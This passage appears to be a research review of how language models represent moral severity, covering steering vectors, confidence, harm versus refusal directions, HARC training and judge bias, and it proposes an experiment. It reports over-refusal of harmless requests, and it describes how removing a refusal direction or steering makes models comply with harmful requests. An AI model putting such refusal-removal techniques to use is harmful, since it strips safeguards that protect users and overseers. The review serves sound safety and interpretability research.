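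Steering improved the models' confidence estimates only sporadically, so Nikas and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which changes the model permanently. Their method discouraged changes to the hidden state outside the ambiguity directions. On a set of ambiguous questions, it reduced Llama-3.3-70B's calibration error, a measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, from 0.543 to 0.090. Using random directions instead reduced the error to 0.136, about 90% of the improvement. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the directions representing ambiguity, and they call any conclusion about how models represent ambiguity preliminary.

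Ambiguity about what happened can change a severity rating without changing how bad the model judges each possible act to be. Consider again the pensioner's son, who may have had permission to empty her account. Suppose a model would rate the act 9 without permission and 0 with it, and averages the two ratings by their probabilities. If it assigns a 90% probability to his having had no permission, its rating is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If an intervention lowers that probability to 50%, the rating falls to 4.5, even though the model would still rate the act 9 without permission. A researcher who steers severity should therefore also ask the model how likely it is that he had permission, and repeat the test with a description that leaves no doubt.

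### Does the model act on its confidence?

The model tested in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) seems to store an assessment of its answer before it has to express one. Adding a high-confidence vector at the token just after the answer raised the confidence rating the model gave later, and adding a low-confidence vector lowered it. Adding the same vectors one token further on had no effect. A separate representation of severity would also have to be stored before the model expressed it.

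Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence also affects what a model does. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option for declining to answer. Without steering, it declined 28.2% of the time. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The steering vectors were at most 6% as long as the typical hidden state, far shorter than those of Miao and Ungar. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% under the strongest steering towards low confidence to 53.7% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. A drop is expected, since a model that answers more questions will attempt harder ones.

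However, Kumaran and colleagues didn't isolate confidence when they built the vector. They compared cases where the best answer was much more probable than declining with cases where the two were closer, so the vector could also have encoded a tendency to decline. In a further analysis, they attributed 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model acts on its confidence. But their measure of confidence included the probability of declining, which is nearly the same as the decision it was supposed to explain.

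Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, avoided this overlap by computing one vector from stated confidence and another from behaviour. They studied three models that write long reasoning before answering. In 84–89% of cases, a model proposed only one distinct answer, but it typically proposed that answer several times, often backtracking with words like "Wait" in between. The confidence vector ran from low to high ratings on a scale from 0 to 9. The commitment vector ran from proposals after which the model continued reasoning to its final proposal. These are the effects of the best version of each vector in Olmo 3 32B:

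| Intervention | Change in confidence rating | Change in probability of backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Add confidence vector | +1.2 | −22 points |
| Subtract confidence vector | −3.5 | +36 points |
| Add commitment vector | +0.6 | −30 points |
| Subtract commitment vector | −0.5 | +26 points |

The confidence vector changed both the rating and the behaviour, while the commitment vector mostly changed the behaviour. Both affected behaviour even though they were nearly at right angles in the relevant layers, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. A severity vector at right angles to a refusal vector might likewise change refusals.

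When Cheng and colleagues steered models to be more confident after they had proposed an answer, the remaining reasoning became about 1,300 tokens shorter on average, with little loss of accuracy. On hard problems, gentle steering from the first token lowered accuracy more, and Olmo's score on a mathematics competition fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model became too confident at early steps where it should have reconsidered. A model's confidence in an answer can therefore be separated from the answer's accuracy at the end of the reasoning, but not at the beginning.

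A model's stated confidence may even reflect how strongly it commits to an answer more than how likely it thinks the answer is to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 16 AUROC points.

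A rating could predict the choice better simply because the model withholds every answer rated below some cut-off. To check this, Kumaran removed the part of the rating that the probabilities of the answer options could explain. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 64, but predicted correctness only at about chance (49). Inside Gemma 4 31B, a probe predicted the choice with an AUROC of 94 right after the answer, before the model had been told that it could withhold the answer. The same hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 66. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

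A severity rating could likewise reflect how readily the model condemns an act or refuses a request more than how bad it judges the act to be. To test this, a researcher could collect severity ratings, then record the model's refusals in separate conversations. If the ratings predicted refusals much better than they predicted human judgments of severity, a vector built from them might mainly control response strength.

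## Is judging something harmful separate from refusing it?

Refusal is the form of response strength that researchers have studied most closely inside models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing that direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers have since often used this direction to measure how harmful a model judges a request to be, which assumes that a model refuses exactly what it judges harmful.

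### Harm first, refusal a few tokens later

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after each request to mark the end of the user's turn. Without these tokens, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, which suggests that refusal forms after the model has read the request. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared hidden states at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt.

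Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so ordinary cases can't show whether a hidden state reflects harm or refusal. The models' mistakes can. Zhao and colleagues checked whether the hidden states for these mistakes were closer to those of refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones:

| Mistake | Last token of the request | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
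| Accepting a harmful request | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to accepted harmless |
| Refusing a harmless request | Closer to accepted harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

The hidden states group by harm at the last token of the request and by the model's behaviour at the last token of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues built one direction from each position. The harmfulness direction is the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, and the refusal direction is the average for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

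The grouping alone is weak evidence, because a hidden state also reflects the token it belongs to. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the last token of a request explained the request's position along a harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. If most harmful requests in a dataset ended with a full stop and most harmless ones with a question mark, the vector could partly represent punctuation.

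### Asking about the harm

Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals couldn't tell the two apart. Zhao and colleagues instead described what a user wanted and asked whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. This reverses the usual pairing, since a harmful request now calls for an agreeable word and a harmless one for a word that resembles a refusal. Their conference slides give these examples:

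| The user wants to make | No steering | Steering along harmfulness | Steering towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changed judgments from harmless to harmful and from harmful to harmless. When steered towards refusal, models generally still answered "No" for harmless requests, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that this steering changes the response but not the judgment.

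The bomb example makes the second half of that conclusion less secure. The refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No" in that example, which would literally mean that the model now judged bomb-making harmless. Zhao and colleagues explain that this direction produces words with a refusing sense whatever the question. If so, the "No" for the cake is weak evidence, because a push towards "No" would hide any change in the judgment. Having the model answer A or B, with the meanings of the labels swapped half the time, would avoid this problem.

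The result for the harmfulness direction has partly replicated. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, used the direction to reverse 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction reversed 23% of answers at first, but none in a repeat that compared it with random vectors of the same length. Park and colleagues used the same question in the experiment where harm-category residuals changed harm judgments and refusals by different amounts.

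### How separate are they?

Other studies disagree about how closely the harm and refusal directions align. In the multilingual model that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined, the harm direction was nearly at right angles to the change that accompanies refusal, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 in any layer. The model detected harm in every language tested but refused unevenly across them, so the same judgment could lead to different responses. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), however, reports cosine similarities of 0.69–0.86 in five models and concludes that harmfulness and refusal largely share a direction.

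Part of the disagreement could come from the examples, as it could for accuracy and stated confidence. Even if a model stored harm and refusal as two separate numbers, the two difference-of-means vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.8 if the model refused 75 of 100 harmful requests and 25 of 100 harmless ones.

Reblitz-Richardson found a similar effect in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The harm direction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with a refusal direction computed later in the prompt, but 0.98 with one computed at the same token from overlapping examples. Reblitz-Richardson calls the 0.98 close to tautological. It also comes from rescaled hidden states, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable.

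Removing the refusal direction is a better test, and its results differ between models. In OLMo-3-7B, removing it lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero but changed the accuracy of the model's moral judgments by no more than two percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing it lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. Refusal and moral judgment therefore seem to overlap more in Llama than in OLMo.

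Reblitz-Richardson also tested what judgment and refusal share by transferring part of the hidden state between similar requests that call for opposite judgments. The transferred part covered up to 16 directions that represent moral content. In OLMo, this reproduced 66% of the effect of transferring the whole state on moral judgment, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction did about as well for refusal, at 33%. With only 42 pairs of requests, the gap between judgment and refusal is statistically uncertain. In Llama, a comparable transfer reproduced 79% of the effect on judgment and 85% of the effect on refusal, so its refusals appear to depend on much broader moral information.

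### Harmful or not, rather than how harmful

All of this evidence is about whether a judgment is separate from the response to it. "Harmful" and "harmless" are verdicts, which this report counts as content rather than strength. Zhao and colleagues' question doesn't distinguish degrees of harm either, since "Certainly" is a reasonable answer to it both for a request to help hide a found banknote and for one to help empty a pensioner's savings.

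The harmfulness direction, like those for the moral foundations, is the difference between two averages. That difference can be the same whether or not grave cases lie further along the direction than minor ones, so building the direction this way can't show whether it represents degrees of harm.

No study appears to have tested whether a request's position along the harmfulness direction tracks how harmful the request is. In the closest experiment, Reblitz-Richardson gave OLMo-3 harmful requests at four levels of severity. The model refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of them, from the mildest level to the most severe. This shows at most a weak link between severity and refusal in a model that rarely refuses, and it is not evidence about the harmfulness direction.

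Reblitz-Richardson also built sets of two and four directions for Llama from contrasts between severity levels. These sets captured 19% and 21% of the moral directions that drive the model's refusals, about as much as sets built from positive and negative sentiment (14% and 24%). The directions that distinguish severity levels are therefore not especially important to Llama's refusals, though the model could still represent severity and use it elsewhere.

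Data for a direct test already exist in *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people each rated 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. A researcher could record each prompt's position along the harmfulness direction and compare it with the average rating. The comparison should use only prompts that people clearly judged harmful, because over the full range, even a direction that only separated harmful from harmless prompts would correlate with the ratings. The prompts should also end with the same token. Averages in the upper-middle part of the scale need particular care because people disagreed most there. An average of 60 could mean that everyone saw moderate harm, or that some saw grave harm and others almost none.

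### Training the two to move together

Steering can strengthen a model's tendency to refuse by degrees. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering harder along any of several refusal directions raises the refusal rate. But the rate rises for harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and at high strengths the gap between the two rates shrinks. Developers who want to increase refusals only for requests the model judges harmful need some way to make the increase depend on that judgment.

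In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to connect judging text harmful with refusing to write it. They did this for safety, because the models could represent text as harmful and still keep writing it. Both they and Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks suppress refusal while leaving much of the harm signal intact.

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state and each direction, at the token position where that direction was found. For a harmful request, the training penalty is:

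max(0, *m* − harm) + max(0, *m* − refusal)

Here *m* is the minimum that both similarities should reach. If *m* were 0.5, a harmful request with similarities of 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal would get a penalty of 0 + 0.4, so training would raise the refusal similarity. For a harmless request, any similarity above zero adds to the penalty. The method applies a similar penalty to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the model recognises the harm only after it starts writing. Other parts of the training teach the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its usual behaviour on harmless ones.

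Chua and colleagues compared HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests:

| Model | Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% |
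| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC hardly changed average scores on general tasks. On a second set of requests that models should answer, Llama refused slightly more often with HARC than without it (8.1% against 7.4%), while Qwen refused less often.

Before HARC training, the two directions in Llama were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers. HARC made them much more similar in the late layers it trained and in the layers after them. How separate a judgment is from a response therefore depends partly on training, so a severity vector that doesn't affect refusals in one version of a model might affect them in the next.

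HARC doesn't make refusal proportional to harm, though. Its formula adds two separate penalties, and every harmful request has the same minimum for both, whether the harm is minor or grave. If a model's refusal signal was weaker for minor harms before this training, the training might remove the difference. OpenAI's training for GPT-5, by contrast, penalises minor violations less than severe ones.

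Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *LLM-VA*, had a similar aim but edited the model's weights directly. They too found that the model represents the decision to answer and the judgment of safety along nearly perpendicular directions, and their edit makes the decision depend on the judgment.

### Responsible, but given an equal chance

Models can also judge much as people do and then recommend something different. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models cases in which two patients needed the same kidney. One patient had a history of behaviour, such as heavy drinking or smoking, that may have contributed to the illness, and the other didn't. Seven of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

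The models rated the first patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5 on average, almost the same as the 4.42 that people gave in an earlier study. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient, while models did so in 9.4% of responses with extended reasoning and 24.7% without it. Most model configurations nearly always chose to allocate the kidney at random. The models also rated a decision based on the patient's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

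The gap seems to arise even when models connect the two questions. Hosseini and colleagues read the reasoning from cases where a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random. Most of these responses acknowledged the patient's responsibility, then set it aside in favor of fairness or equal treatment. Extended reasoning raised the responsibility ratings in five of seven model families and, if anything, made random choices more common.

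This makes the gap different from the one HARC tries to close, in which a model recognises harm but helps anyway and so fails by its developer's standard. A model that declines to punish a patient for drinking may be applying a second moral principle, and many doctors would agree with it. The models' judgments also didn't fully match people's, since the models were less willing to say that the patient was at fault for not getting the kidney.

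The models' choices depended partly on the first patient's responsibility. Without extended reasoning, they favoured the other patient in 37.4% of cases when the first patient had known the risks, but in 12.6% when the first patient had no access to that information. Medical considerations also mattered. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning always chose at random for kidneys and lung cancer treatment, but favoured the non-smoker in 85% of hip replacement cases, where smoking complicates recovery.

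Someone can be fully responsible for a trivial wrong, so responsibility is different from severity. But the same kind of rule could also hide a change in severity. If a researcher edited a model to judge the patient's behaviour as much worse and the model still chose at random, the edit might have changed its judgment without changing its recommendation.

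## Can severity be edited while moral content stays the same?

Nobody appears to have published an edit that makes a model judge a wrong as more severe without changing the rest of its judgment. Such an edit would require a vector that represents severity and contains as little information as possible about the kind of wrong or the verdict. Researchers have already tried most of the steps involved on other properties.

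### Building a severity vector

The researcher starts with pairs of wrongs of the same kind, one mild and one grave, and subtracts the mild one's hidden state from the grave one's. Suppose a toy hidden state has one number each for kind, verdict and severity:

| Contrast | Kind | Verdict | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptied savings minus kept banknote | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Broken arm minus insult | −1 | −1 | 4 |
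| Average | 0 | −1 | 4 |

Averaging over kinds cancels the first number. It can't cancel the second, because grave wrongs are more clearly wrong than mild ones whatever their kind. To remove that part, the researcher computes

*u* − *CC*ᵀ*u*

where *u* is the averaged vector and the columns of *C* are an orthonormal basis of the content directions, meaning vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other that together cover those directions. *C*ᵀ*u* measures how far *u* extends along each of them, and multiplying by *C* turns the measurements back into a vector to subtract. In the example, the content directions are the first two numbers, so (0, −1, 4) becomes (0, 0, 4), or (0, 0, 1) after rescaling to length 1.

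The basis has to be orthonormal because content directions overlap, and subtracting overlapping directions separately removes the shared part twice. For example, if *u* = (1, 0) and the content directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), nothing should remain, because *u* is itself a content direction. Subtracting each projection separately instead gives (1, 0) − (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.36, −0.48), which points partly opposite to *u*.

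Choosing what to put in *C* is harder. Reblitz-Richardson's vectors for the moral foundations run from neutral sentences to moral ones. If their shared part is severity, removing them would also remove the severity the researcher wants to keep. It is safer to contrast different kinds of wrong at equal severity, such as the emptied savings and the broken arm, and to build the verdict direction from small wrongs and equally small good deeds. *C* should include the verdict direction as well as the kinds, because the vector that Liga and colleagues added to change the standard also made evaluations more negative.

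The projection also tests whether the model represents verdict and severity separately. If it represents them as one signed number, the averaged vector lies along the verdict direction, and removing that direction leaves only noise. Rescaling the noise to length 1 would make it look like any other vector, so the researcher should report how much of the original length remains before rescaling. In the example, this is 4 out of 4.12, or 97%.

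Two experiments suggest that projecting out unwanted directions can improve steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) built vectors for ten concepts from examples that came mostly (about 90%) from a single group of topics. One standard method had a steering score of 0.306 with these examples, compared with 0.565 with balanced ones, and its vectors pointed mostly towards the topic (cosine similarity 0.849). Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), strong steering towards analogies made models repeat the word "Imagine" endlessly. Projecting out the directions of a few such words shortened the vector by only 1–5% and cut these collapses by 75–92%. The projection made little difference at ordinary steering strengths.

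### What happens without matched pairs

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, took a safety dataset with severity labels and subtracted the average hidden state for responses at level 0 (safe) from the average at level 3 (the most unsafe). The resulting vector may not isolate severity, because they didn't match the kinds of harm and level 0 means no wrong at all rather than a mild one.

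To find out what the vector contained, the researchers trained a small sparse autoencoder on differences between individual unsafe and safe hidden states. It split these differences into components including hacking, explosives, human trafficking, disinformation and grooming. In a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the whole vector mostly made the model write about cyberattacks. Because the text was more alarming, a reader might have mistaken this change of topic for an increase in severity.

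Some components of the vector also counteracted the others. In both models tested, it included a rejection component, which tended to make the model call a request illegal or withhold details, presumably because many requests in the unsafe set invite that response. In three of four combinations of model and layer, steering with the whole vector left compliance with harmful requests at or below its normal level. After Hiramatsu and colleagues removed the rejection component, the compliance score in one layer of Qwen rose from 0.057 to 0.352, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was much smaller elsewhere, and absent in the later layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A severity vector could have the same problem. If it combined a component for judging something grave with one for declining to discuss it, a weak effect on ratings wouldn't show that the model lacks a severity direction.

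### Adding or scaling

With a vector *u* of length 1, the researcher can either add it or scale along it. Adding moves every hidden state by the same amount. Scaling moves each one in proportion to its distance from a neutral point *b*:

*h*′ = *h* + (*k* − 1)(*h*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *h*·*u* is the position of the hidden state along *u*, and the formula multiplies its distance from *b* by *k*. At *k* = 1 nothing changes, and at *k* = 0.5 the distance halves. Setting *k* = 0 moves every state to the neutral point, and *k* = −1 reflects it to the other side. When *b* is zero, *k* = 0 gives the operation that *MidSteer* (2026) calls concept erasure, and *k* = −1 gives the one it calls concept switch. Cho and colleagues applied the switch to the moral direction.

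Suppose a model gives four acts the signed scores −8, −3, −1 and +2, and recommends a penalty for anything below −2:

| Original | Add 2 | Halve around 0 | Halve around the mean (−2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −6 | −4 | −5.25 |
| −3 | −1 | −1.5 | −2.75 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.5 | −1.75 |
| +2 | +4 | +1 | −0.25 |

Adding 2 changes the third verdict from bad to good. Halving the values keeps every sign, and the first act stays eight times as bad as the third. But halving also raises −3 to −1.5, which is above the threshold, so the model stops recommending a penalty for an act it still judges wrong. A developer could restore the old behaviour by halving the threshold too, if there were a way to find it in the network.

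The last column shows the effect of a badly chosen neutral point. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) scales hidden states around the mean of its data. In a dataset made up mostly of wrongs, the mean also represents a wrong, so halving distances from it turns the good act into a slightly bad one. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) measures positions from the average hidden state of neutral inputs, which suits this purpose better. For moral judgment, the neutral inputs could be choices such as tea over coffee.

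Another option is to set a hidden state's position along a direction, whatever its starting point. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) does this for refusal by removing the state's existing component along the refusal direction and adding a chosen amount, measured from the average for a known behaviour. This makes the effect more uniform across prompts, which is useful for refusal. It would be a serious problem for severity, because keeping the banknote and emptying the savings would end up equally grave.

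Successful scaling can't show that severity is represented separately from the verdict, because scaling would also work if the model represented both with one number. In that case, the researcher would have to leave the verdict direction in, since removing it would leave nothing to scale. A developer who only wants a less harsh model might still be satisfied with scaling.

Scaling severity also requires more than adding to it. Adding requires a direction that controls severity, but scaling requires the same direction to measure it accurately as well, and *Pretty Linear Liars* showed that the directions for control and measurement can differ. If *h*·*u* partly reflects heated wording, doubling it will further exaggerate the severity of minor wrongs described in heated language. Scaling also can't create a signal that is absent, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points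 out about amplification in general. Neutral choices therefore stay neutral, but no value of *k* will make a model recognize a wrong it has missed altogether.

### Raising condemnation with disgust and anger

The closest thing to a severity edit so far uses emotions. *Sparks of Rationality* steered Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, by adding emotion vectors in two late layers and, separately, by telling the model in the prompt to feel the emotion. The model then rated how harmful the acts in short moral stories were and how much they deserved condemnation. With both methods, disgust raised condemnation overall but left the link between condemnation and harm intact.

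A severity edit should produce roughly this pattern, with stronger judgments in the same order. But a correlation doesn't distinguish adding a constant to every rating from multiplying every rating by one, since it stays the same under both. The condemnation measure also covered both wrongness and punishment, which mixes severity with strength of response. The published comparison doesn't show whether the rise was the same for every kind of wrong. Some studies of people have found that disgust mainly affects judgments of purity violations. If it did the same in the model, the edit would be changing which moral standards count.

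Steering the model towards anger made it assign harsher punishments in legal cases, which is a change in response strength. But the anger vector matched its name only loosely, because it also made the model give more to welfare recipients, whereas angry people tend to give less. The paper suggests that the vector may mix anger at a person with moral outrage.

Steering a model towards a character trait can also change how harshly it grades. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) steered three models with trait vectors while the models graded short school answers. Steering towards "evil" or "impolite" lowered the marks, and steering towards "good" or "optimistic" raised them. In two Qwen3 models, no trait moved the average mark by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the changes ranged from −0.10 to +0.23.

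Wu and Henriksson describe this as an overall shift because it affected different simulated students about equally. But marks for English answers moved 2.5 to 3 times as much as marks for science answers, which they attribute to the tighter marking rules in science. Steering gpt-oss-20b towards making things up also raised its marks, by 0.14, perhaps because it overlooked mistakes. A grader that misses errors gives higher marks without being more forgiving of the errors it sees. The moral counterpart would be a model that seems lenient about the pensioner's savings because it missed that the money was hers.

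### Moving a judge's scores in both directions

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled experiment on changing a score without changing what is judged. Their judge models rated answers from 1 to 10. The researchers then added irrelevant cues, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. In Llama-3.1-8B, such negative notes lowered the average score by 1.56 points, even though the answers were unchanged.

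They took cases where a cue had lowered the score by at least two points and subtracted the hidden state without the cue from the one with it. Adding the resulting vector to answers without a cue lowered their scores much as the cue had. Subtracting it from answers with a cue brought the scores back almost to normal. Random vectors of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect.

Xu and colleagues also applied vectors built from one type of cue to other types. These mismatched vectors had less than half the effect of matched ones, but about three to four times the effect of random vectors. The cue types therefore lower scores partly through something they share and partly through something specific to each type. The same test on moral judgment would apply a severity vector built from property wrongs to wrongs against persons. A similar intermediate result would mean that severity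 is partly general and partly tied to the kind of wrong.

The scores measured the quality of answers, and the vectors represented a reaction to gossip about them, so this isn't evidence about severity itself. Xu and colleagues also chose the steering strength that moved scores most while at least 93% of outputs remained valid and the ranking of the answers met a set standard. That was sensible for their purpose, but it made the preserved ranking partly a condition of the experiment rather than a finding.

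### Changing how much a consideration counts

Strength can also mean the weight of one consideration within a judgment. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages. They changed the context by spelling out the benefits, describing the suffering vividly or making the hostages the user's family. Most changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking option. The size of the shift didn't depend on how strictly a model initially followed the rule, so sensitivity to context varied separately from the verdict across models.

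In Llama-3.1-8B, Sauter and Schirmer subtracted the hidden state for each original dilemma from the one for its altered version and averaged the differences. Adding the resulting vector made context matter more in 32 held-out dilemmas. Subtracting it made context matter less and, at the strongest settings, reversed the effect of context. General abilities fell by 1–3 percentage points.

The steering vector was computed from an average that gave more weight to dilemmas where context had pushed the model towards breaking the rule, and none to those where it had pushed the other way. The vector may therefore partly represent "break the rule", in which case steering changed the verdict directly, as well as how much weight the model gave the context. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model judged the killing to be less bad, because it measured only the model's verdict, a choice between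 two acts.

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) found a pair of directions that distinguish utilitarian reasoning, which is based on consequences, from deontological reasoning, which is based on duties. They moved the hidden state just far enough to match a balance between the two chosen by the user. This method could be a way to edit moral content without changing severity, but a researcher would need to check that severity stayed fixed as the balance changed. A shift towards consequences might well make a harmless lie seem less serious.

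### Reversals, doses and answer letters

An edit can work on average and still fail on many individual acts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which standard steering vectors pushed behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. For example, a vector meant to soften judgments might lower severity by 3 points for 70% of wrongs and raise it by 1 point for the rest. Average severity would fall by 1.8 points, but the model would judge 30% of the wrongs more harshly, and their ranking by severity would change.

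Azizi and colleagues trace such reversals to a few directions along which a tiny push has a large and erratic effect on the output. These directions accounted for 1–5% of a typical steering vector's squared length. Steering along them alone reversed the intended behaviour on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the model, layer and task. Removing them from the vector gave better results than the standard vector in all 25 tests on longer text. Those tests covered behaviours such as flattery and toxicity, but not moral judgment.

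Steering strength is another source of error, because the same value can have different effects in different models. *Sparks of Rationality* found that emotion steering worked best at strengths of 20–40 in Qwen3-4B, 80–100 in Qwen3-8B and 8–10 in Olmo-3-7B. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), Wu, Zhao and Chen steered 17 models towards concepts such as Paris. At a fixed raw strength, larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer, but that strength moved the hidden state by 12% to 27% of its length, with no clear relation to the model's size. When the researchers expressed strength as a share of that length and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength, steering still worked in every model, but the trend with size was no longer significant.

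Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering rose with strength, peaked at low to intermediate strength, and then fell as the output broke down. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, saw the same curve across 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. A severity edit towards "worse" could therefore lower the ratings again at high strength, and a researcher who tried only one setting might conclude that the vector pointed the wrong way. Bas and Novak also found that the distance between the positive and negative examples used to build a vector did not predict how well it worked (correlation −0.05). Even if a model's hidden states clearly separate mild wrongs from grave ones, a vector built from that difference may not control severity.

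Steering may reliably change a model's answers without changing its judgment. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, steered four models that classified behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built the vectors with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then kept the vectors but changed the letters, so that A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. The push towards the originally favoured letters was still 3.00 on their scale, compared with 4.63 before the change, while the push towards the intended meaning was −0.33. The effect also carried over from C to Z or 3 when they relabelled the options, so much of the apparent change in moral judgment was a preference for the last label.

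On a different set of everyday acts, which the models labelled bad, OK or good, steering mostly followed the meaning. Gao and colleagues steered in middle layers for this set, but about three quarters of the way through the network in the other test. They found that the letter effect emerges mainly in later layers, so the choice of layer may explain some of the difference. Either way, a severity vector built from numerical ratings could have the same problem.

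Plain instructions in the prompt are a simpler alternative to steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared them with many steering methods and found that steering did not offer a better trade-off between the intended effect and side effects on either of the two models tested. Sauter and Schirmer's results were more favourable to steering, since their strongest steering amplified all three kinds of context more than an instruction did. A developer who wants a milder model has reason to at least try an instruction. However, researchers can learn little about how a model represents severity by telling it to be lenient, so they need steering to study that question.

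### The missing experiment

The experiment needs acts that vary severity within each kind of wrong, and kinds of wrong that play no part in building the vector:

| Acts | Role | Mild or trivial | Grave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Build | Keeping a found banknote | Emptying a pensioner's savings |
| Persons | Build | Insulting a colleague | Breaking a colleague's arm |
| Deception | Test | Lying about liking a gift | Hiding failed brakes from a car buyer |
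| Privacy | Test | Reading a flatmate's postcard | Publishing a patient's records |
| Good acts | Test | Handing the banknote in | Giving a kidney to a stranger |
| Neutral choices | Test | Tea or coffee | Which of two drowning swimmers to save |

Each cell would need dozens of acts, all in flat wording and with the same final token. People would rate every act for severity, kind and verdict, so that the researcher could check that the mild cells are about equally mild. The researcher would use a separate set of wrongs only to choose the layer and the strength of the edit, measured as a fraction of the hidden state's norm. That choice should depend on whether the answers are fluent and valid, not on whether the ranking is preserved, because the ranking is one of the experiment's results.

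The researcher would steer in both directions at several strengths and record five things for every act:

- its severity, on a scale from 0 to 10 and again with the scale reversed
- the verdict
- the kind of wrong, for example by asking what the act "is a matter of"
- its place in the ranking of all the acts
- the penalty the model recommends

The level of the ratings and their order need to be measured separately, as they did for Sunkavalli's essay judges. Probing later layers for kind and verdict would show whether the content directions reappear after the projection.

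The researcher could avoid numerical ratings by asking the model to compare two acts. If the researcher adds the vector only while the model reads about the banknote, the model should become more likely to say that keeping it was worse than insulting a colleague. Adding the vector while the model reads both descriptions should change its answer little.

Steering with random vectors of the same length, also at right angles to the content directions, would show how much effect any vector of that size has. A stricter control would use a vector for nonmoral severity, such as one that runs from drizzle to a hurricane. If it worked as well on theft as the moral vector, the model would have a general scale of magnitude and no special scale for wrongs. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) made a similar comparison when steering models. Vectors built from histories of moral behaviour had more effect than vectors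 built from favourable but morally irrelevant histories in 15 of 16 cases. The paper also left out each type of decision in turn when building the vector, as the test on deception and privacy would.

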